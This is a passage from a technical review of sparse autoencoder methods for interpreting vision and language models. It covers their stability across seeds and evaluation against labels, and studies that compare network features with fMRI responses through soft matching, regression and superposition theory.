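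Some of the unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a short description predicted its activity well. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A single run therefore misses interpretable features that another run would find. A larger share of latents matched across runs in SAEs with an L1 penalty than in TopK SAEs, and in smaller dictionaries than in larger ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's activity and shouldn't be taken for a complete list of the features the model uses.

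An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still learn different features from those it would learn with more data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on several language models with between 5 million and 500 million tokens. With 25 or 50 million tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the largest run. But for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of latents strictly matched one from the largest run after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent after 50 million. They proved that two dictionaries converge if a single dictionary minimises the loss and training finds it, but real SAEs may meet neither condition.

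Vision models have the same problem. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025, *Archetypal SAE*) trained TopK SAEs on DINOv2 four times with different seeds and paired up the dictionary directions. The average cosine similarity was 0.54. They interpret this, as a first approximation, to mean that half the concepts survive retraining and half are replaced. The average alone can't establish that, because it would be the same if every direction had rotated by 57 degrees.

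Suppose a researcher finds that one latent predicts a voxel in a food region better than any other latent. If that latent doesn't reappear when the dictionary is retrained with a new seed, the finding applies only to the original training run. An encoding model that uses the whole dictionary is probably less sensitive to the seed, since two dictionaries that reconstruct the same activity must contain much the same information. But such a model doesn't identify which feature the network and the voxel share.

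### Tying the dictionary to the data

An ordinary SAE can place its dictionary directions anywhere in the layer's activity space. Fel and colleagues instead require each direction to be a weighted average of real activity vectors, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. If the data were the two points (1, 0) and (0, 1), weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would give the direction (0.7, 0.3), but no allowed weights could give (1, −1). The idea comes from archetypal analysis, a statistical method that Cutler and Breiman introduced in 1994.

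DINOv2 produces over 250 million activity vectors for the ImageNet photographs, one for each patch of each image, which is far too many to learn a weight for every one. Fel and colleagues therefore grouped the vectors into 32,000 clusters and used the cluster centres as their data points. Training adjusts only the weights on these centres. A relaxed version adds a small correction to each direction:

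D = WC + Λ

Each row of C is a cluster centre, each row of W contains the weights for one latent, and Λ holds the corrections, which have a fixed maximum length. The encoder and the TopK rule are unchanged. The table compares the relaxed version with three other methods on DINOv2, including the older convex non-negative matrix factorisation.

| Method | Variance rebuilt (R²) | Average similarity between runs |
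|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| Convex matrix factorisation | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 |

The gain in stability is large, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, but part of it may come from the starting point. In the published pseudocode, each direction starts at a cluster centre and the corrections start at zero, so runs that use the same centres begin with identical dictionaries, while ordinary SAEs begin with different random ones. Starting ordinary SAEs from cluster centres too would show how much the constraint itself contributes.

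Stability also does not guarantee correctness, because a method that returned the same wrong dictionary every time would score a perfect 1. To test correctness, Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects each, drawn from known sets of 9 to 20, and trained SAEs with exactly one latent per possible object. For each object they took the latent that best indicated its presence. On DINOv2 the average accuracy was 81 per cent for TopK and 94 per cent for the relaxed archetypal SAE. The TopK figure is less impressive than it sounds, since with twenty possible objects, always answering "absent" would be right 80 per cent of the time. The test is also easier than real use, where nobody knows how many features to look for.

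### Comparing latents with human labels

If people have already labelled what is in a set of images, researchers can check whether any latent matches the labels. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, did this with 312 bird attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and with the 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO. They treated each latent as either on or off and compared it with each label using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For example, if a latent is on for 100 images and 60 of them show a striped breast, its precision is 0.6. If the collection contains 120 images of striped breasts, the latent's recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is 0.55.

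Some latents will match a label by luck, so Klotz and colleagues ran the same procedure on an SAE with random, untrained weights. Its scores rose steadily as they enlarged the dictionary from 128 to 4,096 latents, because a larger dictionary has more chances of a lucky match. After they subtracted this baseline, the trained SAEs still scored clearly better than chance, but their latents did much worse than classifiers trained to read the same labels directly from the network's activity. The network therefore contains information about the labels that individual latents do not isolate. The average monosemanticity score, by contrast, barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

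Brain comparisons need the same kind of baseline. A researcher who searches thousands of latents for the best match to each of thousands of voxels will find strong matches even if the SAE has learned nothing.

#### Split and absorbed concepts

An SAE can capture a concept even when no single latent matches its label well, because it may spread the concept over several latents, which is called feature splitting. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a striped belly, which an SAE may divide into one latent for stripes and another for bellies. They therefore also searched for groups of up to three latents. They picked the latent that best fit the label, set aside the images it covered, and looked for another latent that fit the rest. These groups consistently matched the labels better than single latents did. A group counts as on when any of its members is on, so the method suits a bird latent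 that has split into gulls and sparrows better than it suits the striped belly, since a bird with striped wings would also turn on the striped-belly group.

In feature absorption, a general latent stops responding to cases that a more specific latent covers. Paulo and Belrose describe a language-model example in which a latent for words starting with L may stay off for "lion" because "lion" has its own latent. A visual equivalent would be a dog latent that responds to every breed except Dalmatians. Sparsity encourages this because representing a Dalmatian with separate dog and spots latents takes two active latents, while a Dalmatian latent whose direction includes the general dog direction takes only one.

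Feature splitting and feature absorption both make a model and a brain look less alike than they are. If a voxel responds to all dogs and an SAE has a separate latent for each breed, each latent will correlate only weakly with the voxel. If the SAE has a dog latent that doesn't fire for Dalmatians, the voxel will seem to respond to a broader category than the network represents, although the gap may be only in the SAE.

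#### Editing one thing at a time

A match between a latent and a label shows only that the two are correlated, and the latent may be responding to something that often appears with the labelled object. Klotz and colleagues found such a case for "sports ball". The four images that activated the matching latent most strongly were all related to tennis, but one had no visible ball. A voxel that responds to open green courts could correlate well with this latent, and a researcher relying on the label would mistakenly report a shared representation of balls.

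To separate such cases, they used an image generator to edit photographs. They made 2,933 pairs of bird pictures in which one attribute changed, for instance from a solid to a spotted breast, and 2,534 pairs of COCO scenes in which one kind of object was missing from the second picture. Their score is the rise in activity of the latents matched to the new attribute plus the fall in those matched to the old one. If the edit increases the share of images that activate the "spotted" latents by 30 percentage points and reduces the share that activate the "solid" latents by 20 points, the score is 0.5. The score was close to zero for untrained SAEs and random activity.

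Trained SAEs did better, but a larger dictionary was often worse. For TopK SAEs on CLIP's representations of birds, the match with the labels kept improving up to 2,048 latents, while the score on the edited pictures peaked early and then dropped sharply. The added latents apparently responded to things that occur together with an attribute rather than to the attribute itself. The decline was milder with DINOv2. The edits also weren't perfectly clean, since latents matched to attributes that the edit should have left alone still switched on or off about 21 per cent of the time for birds and 12 per cent for COCO scenes.

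Like class purity, these scores depend on which labels people chose. The latents that best matched "orange upperparts" responded to orange birds whether the colour was on the upper or lower part of the body. This counts as a failure, although "orange" is a consistent concept.

#### Descriptions that predict activity

Another approach, which needs no labels, tests whether a description of a latent predicts when it will be active. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted this method from language models. They divided each image into sixteen squares and had one model caption every square. A second model, Gemma, was given the captions from five of a latent's top images and the latent's activity in each square, and proposed a concept. Gemma then used this concept to predict the latent's activity in five other top images and five random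 ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

Chiaburu and colleagues tested 27 combinations of SAE type, vision model and image collection. Reconstruction was good, with R² between 0.89 and 0.99, but average description scores were only 0.02 to 0.43. When they shuffled the captions as a control, the score for one dictionary dropped from 0.35 to −0.01, so the descriptions contained real information. However, shuffling the captions doesn't show what an untrained SAE would have scored. The description score did not correlate strongly with the monosemanticity score or with any standard measure of the dictionaries, so researchers can't assume a dictionary that does well on one measure will do well on another.

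The low scores are weak evidence against the linear representation hypothesis in the title, which holds that concepts correspond to directions in activity space. A caption of a small square leaves out much of what the square shows, and Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that errors in captioning, explaining and predicting add up. Some of the dictionaries were also hardly sparse. About half the latents were active at once in the SAEs with an L1 penalty, and a fifth in the TopK SAEs. In the third type, which picks its latents one after another, fewer than 1 per cent were active. Its scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.43 and included the highest in the study.

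### Naming a latent by switching it on

Descriptions based on top images have the same weakness as labels, because whatever those images have in common can end up in the description. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, tried to avoid this by giving a vision-language model a plain white picture. They added one latent's dictionary direction to the vision network's activity at every position and prompted the language model to describe the picture. Anything it described beyond a blank picture had to come from the latent or from the language model's own tendencies. To check for those tendencies, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of the same length and with other latents' directions, and the resulting descriptions did much worse on every test.

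They compared this method with showing the language model a latent's top five images, with a heatmap marking where the latent was active, and with a combination of the two. Their tests included whether the latent was active in the regions that matched the description, and whether pictures generated from the description activated the latent. These are the results for the vision network of Gemma 3:

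| Test of the description | White image, latent added | Top images with heatmaps | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the latent's active regions and the regions described | 0.211 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| Chance that a generated picture activates the latent more than a random photograph does | 0.675 | 0.791 | 0.838 |
| Average activation by generated pictures | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.505 |

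The white-image method was competitive only on overlap, but in one sample it avoided naming an animal when the latent represented the background. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 latents on which the methods differed most in overlap. The descriptions based on heatmaps had this error for 125 of them, and those from the white-image method had it for none. For one latent, the description based on the top images was a bird on a branch, while the white-image method's was a tangle of thin branches with berries. Hiding everything outside the active region reduced the number of errors from 125 to 23. Because the 300 latents were extreme cases, these counts don't give the error rate for a typical latent.

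The combined method made the same mistake for 116 of the 300 latents, despite having the best scores in the lower two rows of the table. The test with generated pictures may be too lenient to catch it. A generated picture of a bird on a branch also contains a branch, so it would activate a branch latent and make the wrong description look right. Agreement between the two separate methods is a more useful sign that a description is right. The more similar their descriptions of a latent were, the better the one based on top images did in the tests with generated pictures.

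In a brain comparison, this mistake would mislabel a correct match. A voxel and a latent might both respond to branches, and the researcher would report a shared representation of birds. Even when the name is correct, the white-image method shows only that adding the direction changes what the language model reports. The vision network may not rely on this direction when it processes ordinary photographs, where such a strong and uniform change may never occur.

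### Concepts that one direction cannot hold

The methods discussed so far assume that a concept is either absent or present to some degree. A car's pose doesn't fit this assumption, because the car can face any way around a full circle. Suppose a network represents the car's angle θ as the activity (cos θ, sin θ) of two neurons. This activity traces a circle as the car turns. Researchers call such a curve or surface in activity space a manifold. A latent with the direction (1, 0) takes the value cos θ when this is positive. Its value is 0.5 whether the car has turned 60 degrees left or right, so this latent alone can't represent the pose.

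In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found manifolds in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, such as a loop for the days of the week and a curved surface for colours. When they moved the model's activity gradually from one day to the next, the output changed smoothly, which suggests that the shape affects what the model does.

An SAE can represent a manifold in two ways. A small fixed group of latents can span the space that contains the manifold, so that their relative strengths give the position on it. Or each latent can cover one stretch of the manifold, much as V1 neurons divide up edge orientations. In tests on artificial data with known manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues found that a small group spanned each manifold best when about four latents were active at a time. With fewer, the SAE split the manifolds across unrelated latents, and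 with more, many redundant latents responded to each point. The latents of real SAEs mixed the two ways, so the manifold was rarely visible in any single latent.

Manifolds may also explain some of the differences between seeds. Suppose one SAE covers the car's circle with three latents pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can rebuild every pose with non-negative strengths. But the closest directions in the two sets are 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5, so by Paulo and Belrose's standard the two SAEs share no latents. Consistent with this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues, as summarised by Ghosh and colleagues, found that latents that change with the seed tend to cluster in low-dimensional spaces that recur across runs. It is unknown how much of the instability in vision models has this cause.

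*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to such concepts. Its block-sparse featurizers arrange the latents in small blocks. In the simplest version, the encoder calculates each block's length (the square root of the sum of its squared values), keeps the k longest blocks and sets the others to zero. Each kept block retains all its values, which may be negative. A block for the car's pose might have the values 0.6 and −0.8. Its length of 1 indicates how strongly the concept is present, and the ratio and signs of the values give the angle.

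Fel and colleagues tested this on artificial data made by adding together points from circles, spheres and other known shapes. The blocks recovered between 93 and 97 per cent of the variance of each shape's contribution, close to the maximum possible 99 per cent. A TopK SAE recovered about 53 per cent. The comparison favours blocks because the data were generated in exactly the way the method assumes, so the results on real networks are more informative. In DINOv3, blocks described the activity more compactly than single directions did, and most concepts took up two to four dimensions. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, neurons that earlier researchers had described as separate curve detectors turned out to read from one continuous manifold of curves.

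If visual cortex and an SAE both divide up the same continuous variable but place the divisions differently, pairing single latents with single neurons will understate how much they share. A voxel that averages over neurons whose preferences together cover every pose will presumably track the length of the pose block's vector but show little of its angle. Matching the block's individual values to voxels wouldn't help, because rotating the block's axes doesn't change the activity it reconstructs. A comparison with the brain would therefore have to treat the whole block as the feature.

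## Shared features hidden by mixed neurons: the matching and regression experiments

If mixed neurons can hide features that two networks share, alignment scores should rise when SAE latents replace the neurons. Longon and colleagues tested this first on small artificial networks whose features they had chosen, then on image classifiers, and finally by predicting fMRI responses in the NSD dataset.

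### Pairing neurons one by one

Mixing does the most damage to alignment scores that pair individual neurons. When two layers have the same number of neurons, a researcher can search for the one-to-one pairing with the highest average correlation between partners. Most layers differ in size, which rules out such a pairing. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, solved this problem by allowing fractional partners. Their soft-matching score is

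score = max Σ Pᵢⱼrᵢⱼ

Here rᵢⱼ is the correlation between neuron i in the first layer and neuron j in the second over a shared set of images, and Pᵢⱼ is the weight of that pairing. "Max" means that the score uses the permitted weights that give the largest sum. Weights can't be negative, and if the layers have N₁ and N₂ neurons, each first-layer neuron's weights must add up to 1/N₁ and each second-layer neuron's to 1/N₂. All neurons in a layer so count equally, including those without a good partner.

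The following example uses invented correlations. Layer A has two neurons and layer B has three. Each neuron in A has a total weight of 1/2 to divide among the neurons in B, and each neuron in B receives a total of 1/3.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | correlation 0.9, weight 1/3 | correlation 0.6, weight 1/6 | correlation 0.1, weight 0 |
| A2 | correlation 0.2, weight 0 | correlation 0.5, weight 1/6 | correlation 0.8, weight 1/3 |

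A1 and A2 each give most of their weight to their best partner and split B2 between them. Multiplying each correlation by its weight and adding the results gives a score of 0.75. For layers of equal size, the best weights form a one-to-one pairing, and the score is the average correlation between partners.

An older method, semi-matching, pairs each neuron in the first layer with its best match in the second, even if other neurons have the same match. Khosla and Williams show that this favours large layers. Suppose layers X and Y have three neurons each, with no correlation between the layers, and layer Z contains copies of all six. Semi-matching gives both X and Y a perfect score of 1 with Z, although they score 0 with each other. Soft matching gives each of them 0.5 with Z, because half of Z's neurons have no counterpart in that layer. This matters for SAEs because a large dictionary offers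 more possible matches. Longon and colleagues calculated both scores and got very similar results.

Rotating a network's activity turns each neuron into a blend of the original ones but preserves the distances between images, so RSA and CKA scores don't change. The soft-matching score does change, and Khosla and Williams used this to test whether the division of activity among neurons is arbitrary. They trained the same image classifier twice from different random weights and gradually rotated the activity of one copy. The more they rotated it, the lower the soft-matching score became, in both early and late layers. The same happened with two different architectures and with two different training collections. Neurons in separately trained networks therefore resemble each other more than random blends of those neurons would. Such networks presumably also mix their features in partly similar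 ways, which limits how much the mixing can hide shared features.

### How mixing lowers the score

Longon and colleagues treat each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of features, and assume that the features are uncorrelated and vary equally. Suppose one neuron responds only to feature z₁, which has a variance of 1, and another neuron responds to z₁ + z₂ + z₃. The two neurons vary together only through z₁, so their covariance is 1. The variances of uncorrelated features add up, so the mixed neuron has a variance of 3. The correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations:

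r = 1 ÷ (√1 × √3) = 0.58

For a neuron that mixes n features equally, the same calculation gives 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two features and 0.32 for ten. If every neuron in one system is pure and every neuron in the other mixes n features equally, the soft-matching score cannot exceed 1/√n, however the neurons are matched.

Two mixed neurons can also match badly. If one responds to z₁ + z₂ and the other to z₂ + z₃, their covariance is again 1, but both have a variance of 2, so they correlate at 0.5. Suppose one network's three neurons mix features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6, while another's mix 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 6 and 1. Each neuron shares at most one feature with any neuron in the other network, so the soft-matching score is 0.5, even though both networks respond to the same six features.

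Real features are often correlated, for example because they tend to appear in the same photographs, and this makes the loss smaller. If every pair of features correlated at 0.2, the neuron that mixes features 1 and 2 would correlate with the neuron that mixes features 2 and 3 at 0.67 instead of 0.5.

None of these calculations requires superposition. A network with enough neurons to give each feature its own could still mix features, and its soft-matching score would be reduced just as much. If the score rises when researchers replace neurons with latents, this is therefore evidence that the neurons were mixed, but not that features outnumber neurons. Longon and colleagues also prove that the score would be 1 if a method recovered the shared features exactly. Exact recovery is possible when few enough features are active at once and the mixing keeps them distinguishable.

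The derivation also complicates an earlier brain comparison. Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers with the responses of four NSD participants in the ventral pathway of higher visual cortex and in two other pathways, which researchers associate with functions such as recognising actions and guiding movement. Regression scores hardly differed between classifiers or between pathways. With soft matching, all four classifiers resembled the ventral pathway more than the other two, and convolutional networks resembled it more than transformers did. Khosla and Williams regard this as an advantage of soft matching, the stricter score. But the transformers may have scored lower because they mix the same features differently, rather than because they represent different features, and soft matching can't distinguish between these explanations.

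### Toy networks with known features

Longon and colleagues generated about ten million artificial inputs, each a list of 64 features. Each feature had a 10 per cent chance of being active, and active features took a random value between 0 and 1, so the average input had 6.4 active features. They trained small networks to compress each list into 8, 16 or 32 neurons and then rebuild it. Training penalised errors on some features more than others, which favoured keeping those features and dropping the rest when a network had few neurons. For each size, they trained two networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

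The weights of these networks link features directly to neurons, so the researchers could check which features each network had kept and how it had spread them over its neurons. Larger networks had more features in common. Across the shared features, almost every neuron's weights correlated at less than 0.5 with those of the most similar neuron in the other network. The networks had therefore mixed the same features in different ways, as the theory assumes.

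Longon and colleagues then trained a TopK SAE with 64 latents on the activity of each network. At every size, the latents correlated better with the true features than the neurons did, so the SAEs had undone at least some of the mixing. The researchers calculated alignment scores on inputs held out from SAE training. For networks with 16 and 32 neurons, soft-matching scores were much higher between latents than between neurons. With 32 neurons, both networks represented nearly all 64 features, so the correct score was close to 1, and the latents' score approached it. They attribute the remaining gap to the SAEs' reconstruction errors and to limits on what an SAE can separate.

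With 8 neurons, the score fell instead. Longon and colleagues suspect it fell because these two networks shared few features. If so, the lower score may be more accurate, because latents for different features shouldn't match. But the SAEs' advantage over neurons in matching the true features was also smallest at this size, so the SAEs may have recovered the features poorly. A drop in the score is therefore hard to interpret even in an experiment with known features, and researchers don't know the true features of a real network.

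### Image classifiers trained from different seeds

To see whether the effect occurs in full-sized networks, Longon and colleagues trained pairs of networks on ImageNet. The networks in each pair had the same architecture, either ResNet50 or the vision transformer ViT-B/16, but different seeds. They then trained SAEs on the networks' activity and repeated the soft-matching comparison. The results broadly agreed with those for the toy networks but depended on depth. In ResNet50, replacing neurons with latents raised the score in a deep layer and lowered it in an intermediate one.

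Longon and colleagues suggest that deep layers represent more complex features, each of which appears in fewer images, and that such sparse features are more likely to be in superposition. Simpler features in the intermediate layer may already have fairly pure neurons. The SAE would then have little to separate, and its reconstruction errors would outweigh any benefit.

This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. If higher scores count as evidence of superposition and lower scores as evidence of SAE errors, no result could count against the hypothesis. Researchers could test the explanation by independently measuring how mixed the neurons in each layer are. If it is right, layers with purer neurons should benefit less from an SAE.

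### Why regression needs latents on one side only

Regression, the method behind encoding models, bases each prediction on all the source's neurons rather than pairing neurons, so it can undo some mixing without an SAE. If none of the neurons' mixtures is redundant, a weighted sum of neurons can reproduce any feature exactly unless the features outnumber the neurons. Regression is therefore a better test of superposition than soft matching, whose score falls with any kind of mixing.

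The earlier example of three features in two neurons shows how large the loss can be. When only one feature is active, with strength s, the two neurons' activity is s times one of the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) or (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose a target neuron in another network responds equally to all three features, so its activity is always s. If the three features are equally common and equally strong, the target has zero correlation with both source neurons, and the best linear prediction is the target's average. But the SAE's latents are (s, 0, 0), (0, s, 0) or (0, 0, s), and their sum predicts the target perfectly.

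The target doesn't need an SAE, because regression can recombine the features. If the target neuron's activity is 0.7z₁ + 0.3z₂ and the source's latents are the features themselves, regression only has to find the weights 0.7 and 0.3. Longon and colleagues considered this especially useful for comparisons with the brain, because they thought the available voxel data were too limited to train a reliable SAE.

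The researchers used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, and tested its predictions on data left out of the fitting. For both the toy networks and the image classifiers, one network's latents generally predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's own neurons did. Both sets of predictors had the same target, so the difference must come from the predictors.

Regression with latents on both sides mostly gave worse results than regression with neurons on both sides. Only the toy networks with 32 neurons improved. Longon and colleagues suggest that the errors of two imperfect SAEs may add up, and that two enlarged sets of latents may contain redundant or spurious dimensions that make the regression harder. They argue that soft matching between latents could still improve despite these errors because mixing had reduced the score between neurons so severely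 that even a flawed separation helped.

If both SAEs had recovered the same features, regression from one set of latents to the other would have been almost perfect. It wasn't, so either the networks don't share all their features or the SAEs don't recover the shared ones well enough. The second is a serious possibility because SAE latents change so much with the random seed. A latent that exists in only one of the two dictionaries is hard to predict from the other, even if the networks are very similar. This comparison is also less direct than the one in which both regressions predict neurons, because latents and neurons may not be equally easy to predict.

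### Predicting voxels in higher visual cortex

For the brain comparison, Longon and colleagues used the four NSD participants who saw all of their 10,000 photographs three times, and averaged the three responses to each photograph. They predicted the responses of 7,000 to 9,000 voxels per person in a broad region covering the higher stages of the ventral pathway. The predictors came from late layers of standard, publicly available versions of ResNet50 and ViT-B/16. They trained the SAEs only on the networks' activity.

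In the first participant, replacing neurons with latents improved predictions by 13.9 per cent for ResNet50 and 3.5 per cent for the transformer. The main text covers only this participant, whom Longon and colleagues call representative. They report the other three participants' results in an appendix and describe them as highly consistent. Agreement among four people makes a chance result less likely, but all four come from the same dataset and saw the same kind of photographs.

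The percentages are gains in the correlation between predicted and measured responses, presumably relative to the neurons' score. If so, an average correlation of 0.50 would rise to 0.57 for ResNet50 and 0.52 for the transformer. For a voxel with these correlations, the variance explained would rise from 25 per cent to about 32 and 27 per cent respectively. The researchers divided their scores by each participant's average noise ceiling, which doesn't affect the relative gain because the divisor is the same for neurons and latents.

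Longon and colleagues note that even modest gains matter with data this noisy. They interpret the improvement as a sign that the latents are closer to the brain's features than the network's neurons are. However, the score averages over thousands of voxels, each predicted from all the latents. It doesn't show which latents produced the gain, or whether the gain was spread across the region or concentrated in areas such as the face and food patches.

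The gain for ResNet50 was four times that for the transformer, for unclear reasons. ResNet50 may have more features in superposition in the layer studied, or its SAE may have worked better. Either way, two networks with similar scores could rank differently depending on whether researchers use neurons or latents. A ranking of networks by how well their neurons predict the brain may therefore partly reflect how each network arranges its features.

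### Could any larger set of predictors do the same?

Besides being purer than neurons, latents usually outnumber them, and each latent is a nonlinear function of the neurons because ReLU or TopK sets most values to zero. Either difference could improve predictions even if the SAE had not found the network's features. The extra predictors can capture relationships that a weighted sum of neurons misses, though they can't raise the score merely by fitting noise, because the researchers tested the predictions on held-out data.

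In the example with three features, the sum of the latents predicted the target perfectly because it equalled s, the length of the source's activity vector. A researcher could calculate that length as the square root of the sum of the two neurons' squared values, without knowing that there were three features or what their directions were. A large set of ReLU units with random weights could also approximate it. Better predictions from a nonlinear transformation are therefore weak evidence that the transformation has separated the right features.

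Longon and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and ran a control with random, untrained SAEs. If trained latents do better than random ones, the whole difference cannot be due to size, sparsity and the presence of a nonlinearity. The control is easy to beat in the soft-matching tests, because there is no reason a random latent should resemble any particular trained latent in the other network. It is stricter in regression, which can combine random latents in any way that helps.

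The control doesn't rule out benefits of training that are unrelated to superposition. An SAE learns which patterns of activity are common. If a network gives all pictures of dogs similar activity, the SAE may devote a latent to them, whether or not the network uses "dog" as a feature. Such a latent could help predict voxels in cortex that responds to categories. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE may be constructing new representations instead of disentangling existing ones. Researchers could test this by predicting the same responses from an equally large autoencoder trained without the sparsity limit, or by fitting a nonlinear model directly to the neurons. If these did as well as the SAE, there would be little reason to credit its predictions to the separation of features.

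The random SAE would be most useful for the brain data, where nobody knows the correct answer. In discussing those results, Longon and colleagues compare the trained latents only with the networks' neurons and give no score for random latents. The 13.9 per cent gain could therefore include some benefit that any sparse, nonlinear set of predictors of the same size would bring. Such a benefit is plausible because a voxel's response may well depend nonlinearly on a network's activity even without superposition.

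### Is disentangling necessary?

Longon and colleagues conclude in their abstract that disentangling superposition is "necessary" for these scores to reveal the true alignment between two systems, and they kept the word in the 2026 version in the proceedings of UniReps, a workshop on representations in neural models. The theory supports this claim in a narrow sense. When two systems have the same features in different mixtures, the soft-matching score between their neurons must fall below 1, and recovering the features would restore it. The toy networks with 16 and 32 neurons show that an SAE can do much of this in practice.

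"Hidden" is too strong a word for the regression results. If the reported gains are relative, ResNet50's neurons already achieved 88 per cent of the latents' score in predicting voxels and the transformer's neurons achieved 97 per cent, so most of the measurable alignment was visible without an SAE. SAEs sometimes lowered the score, as they did for the 8-neuron networks, for ResNet50's intermediate layer and for regression between two sets of latents. The evidence fits the weaker conclusion that separating features often reveals similarity that a comparison of neurons misses. Researchers can also check scores against "true alignment" only in the toy networks, where they know the features.

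In their discussion, Longon and colleagues say they can't verify directly how real image networks arrange their features, and that it is uncertain whether brains use superposition at all. Other studies have found neurons and voxels with similar responses across networks and across people, so separately trained networks, or different brains, may converge on similar mixtures. In that case, mixing would lower their scores less than the theory suggests. Longon and colleagues also mention two problems with SAEs, unstable features and feature absorption, and they didn't search widely for a better type. Their hypothesis doesn't depend on SAEs, and they would like to see the tests repeated with improved methods.

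They tested only a few networks and one brain dataset, and their theory covers only scores that pair individual units. A follow-up by several of the same researchers, *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026), extended the theory to regression, RSA and CKA but left open whether the effect occurs in biological recordings.

Longon and colleagues also speculate that superposition could explain why image classifiers have stopped getting better at predicting the brain even as their accuracy improves. The most accurate networks may pack more features into their neurons, which would hide some of their similarity to the brain. If so, SAEs should improve brain predictions more for accurate networks than for less accurate ones. Two networks with different architectures aren't enough to test this, but researchers could apply the same procedure to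 a series of networks that differ mainly in accuracy.

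## Why similarity scores fall when features are packed together

Soft-matching scores drop when two systems divide the same features differently among their neurons. Liu and colleagues prove that when features outnumber neurons, two systems can represent exactly the same features and still get scores near zero from RSA, CKA and regression. This can happen even though RSA and CKA compare images instead of neurons, and rotating a system's activity doesn't change their scores. The proof relies on strong assumptions that real networks and brains may not meet.

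### How overlapping patterns enter the score

Suppose a system represents n features with m neurons. For each image, z lists the strengths of the features and y lists the activity of the neurons. Liu and colleagues assume that the system is linear:

y = Az

Each column of the matrix A is the pattern of activity that one feature produces. If m is smaller than n, the system is in superposition, and the columns can't all be perpendicular to one another.

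RSA and linear CKA both start from a table of similarities between images. Liu and colleagues measure similarity by the dot product of two activity patterns, rather than by their correlation. For images i and j, this gives

yᵢ · yⱼ = (Azᵢ) · (Azⱼ) = zᵢᵀ(AᵀA)zⱼ

The matrix AᵀA is a Gram matrix, written G. Its entry for any two features is the dot product of their patterns, which measures how much they overlap. If all the patterns were perpendicular and had a length of 1, the similarity of two images would depend only on the features they share. When patterns overlap, photographs of a cat and a car can evoke similar activity without sharing any features.

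To compare two systems, RSA correlates their tables. The main ingredient is the average product of matching entries, (zᵢᵀG₁zⱼ)(zⱼᵀG₂zᵢ). Liu and colleagues assume that the features are uncorrelated, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Over many images, zⱼzⱼᵀ then averages out to the identity matrix and drops out of the product, leaving zᵢᵀG₁G₂zᵢ. Averaging over the images i in the same way leaves the trace of G₁G₂, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two Gram matrices. After division by the spread of each table, the score is

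score ≈ Tr(G₁G₂) ÷ √(Tr(G₁²) × Tr(G₂²))

The formula no longer contains the features themselves, only their patterns of activity. Linear CKA has the same limit. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that the two scores can still differ when these assumptions fail, because their final steps discard different information.

The earlier example of three features in two neurons shows the effect. One system represents the features along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose another uses (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) for the same features. Their Gram matrices contain these overlaps:

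| Features | Overlap in system 1 | Overlap in system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature with itself | 1 | 1 |
| First and second | −0.5 | 0 |
| First and third | −0.5 | 0.71 |
| Second and third | −0.5 | 0.71 |

The first row stands for three entries in each matrix, and each of the other rows stands for two. The products of matching entries add up to 1.58, and the squared entries add up to 4.5 for system 1 and 5.0 for system 2. The score is 1.58 ÷ √(4.5 × 5.0), or 0.33. If system 2 had used system 1's triangle turned by 90 degrees, the overlaps would have been identical and the score would have been 1. Packing features together therefore lowers the score only if the two systems pack them differently.

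### How far the score can fall

Liu and colleagues get a numerical prediction by assuming that the two systems' patterns have nothing to do with each other. They fill both matrices with independent random numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature's overlap with itself is then m on average. Its overlap with any other feature is zero on average, but the square of that overlap averages m. These chance overlaps cancel when one compares the two systems, yet they still add to each system's own sum of squares in the denominator. The expected score is about

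m ÷ (m + n + 1)

(Liu and colleagues print m + n − 2 as the denominator in one place, which makes little difference at realistic sizes.)

Regression falls for a related reason. The features span n dimensions, and the first system's m neurons cover only m of them. A weighted sum of these neurons can reproduce the part of a target neuron's activity that lies in those dimensions and nothing else. With independent random patterns, that part makes up m/n of the variance on average, as long as m is no larger than n. For two systems that represent the same 100 features, the expected scores are:

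| Neurons in each system | RSA or linear CKA | Variance explained by regression |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Liu and colleagues checked their formulas on simulated data, and the results closely matched the predictions for all three scores.

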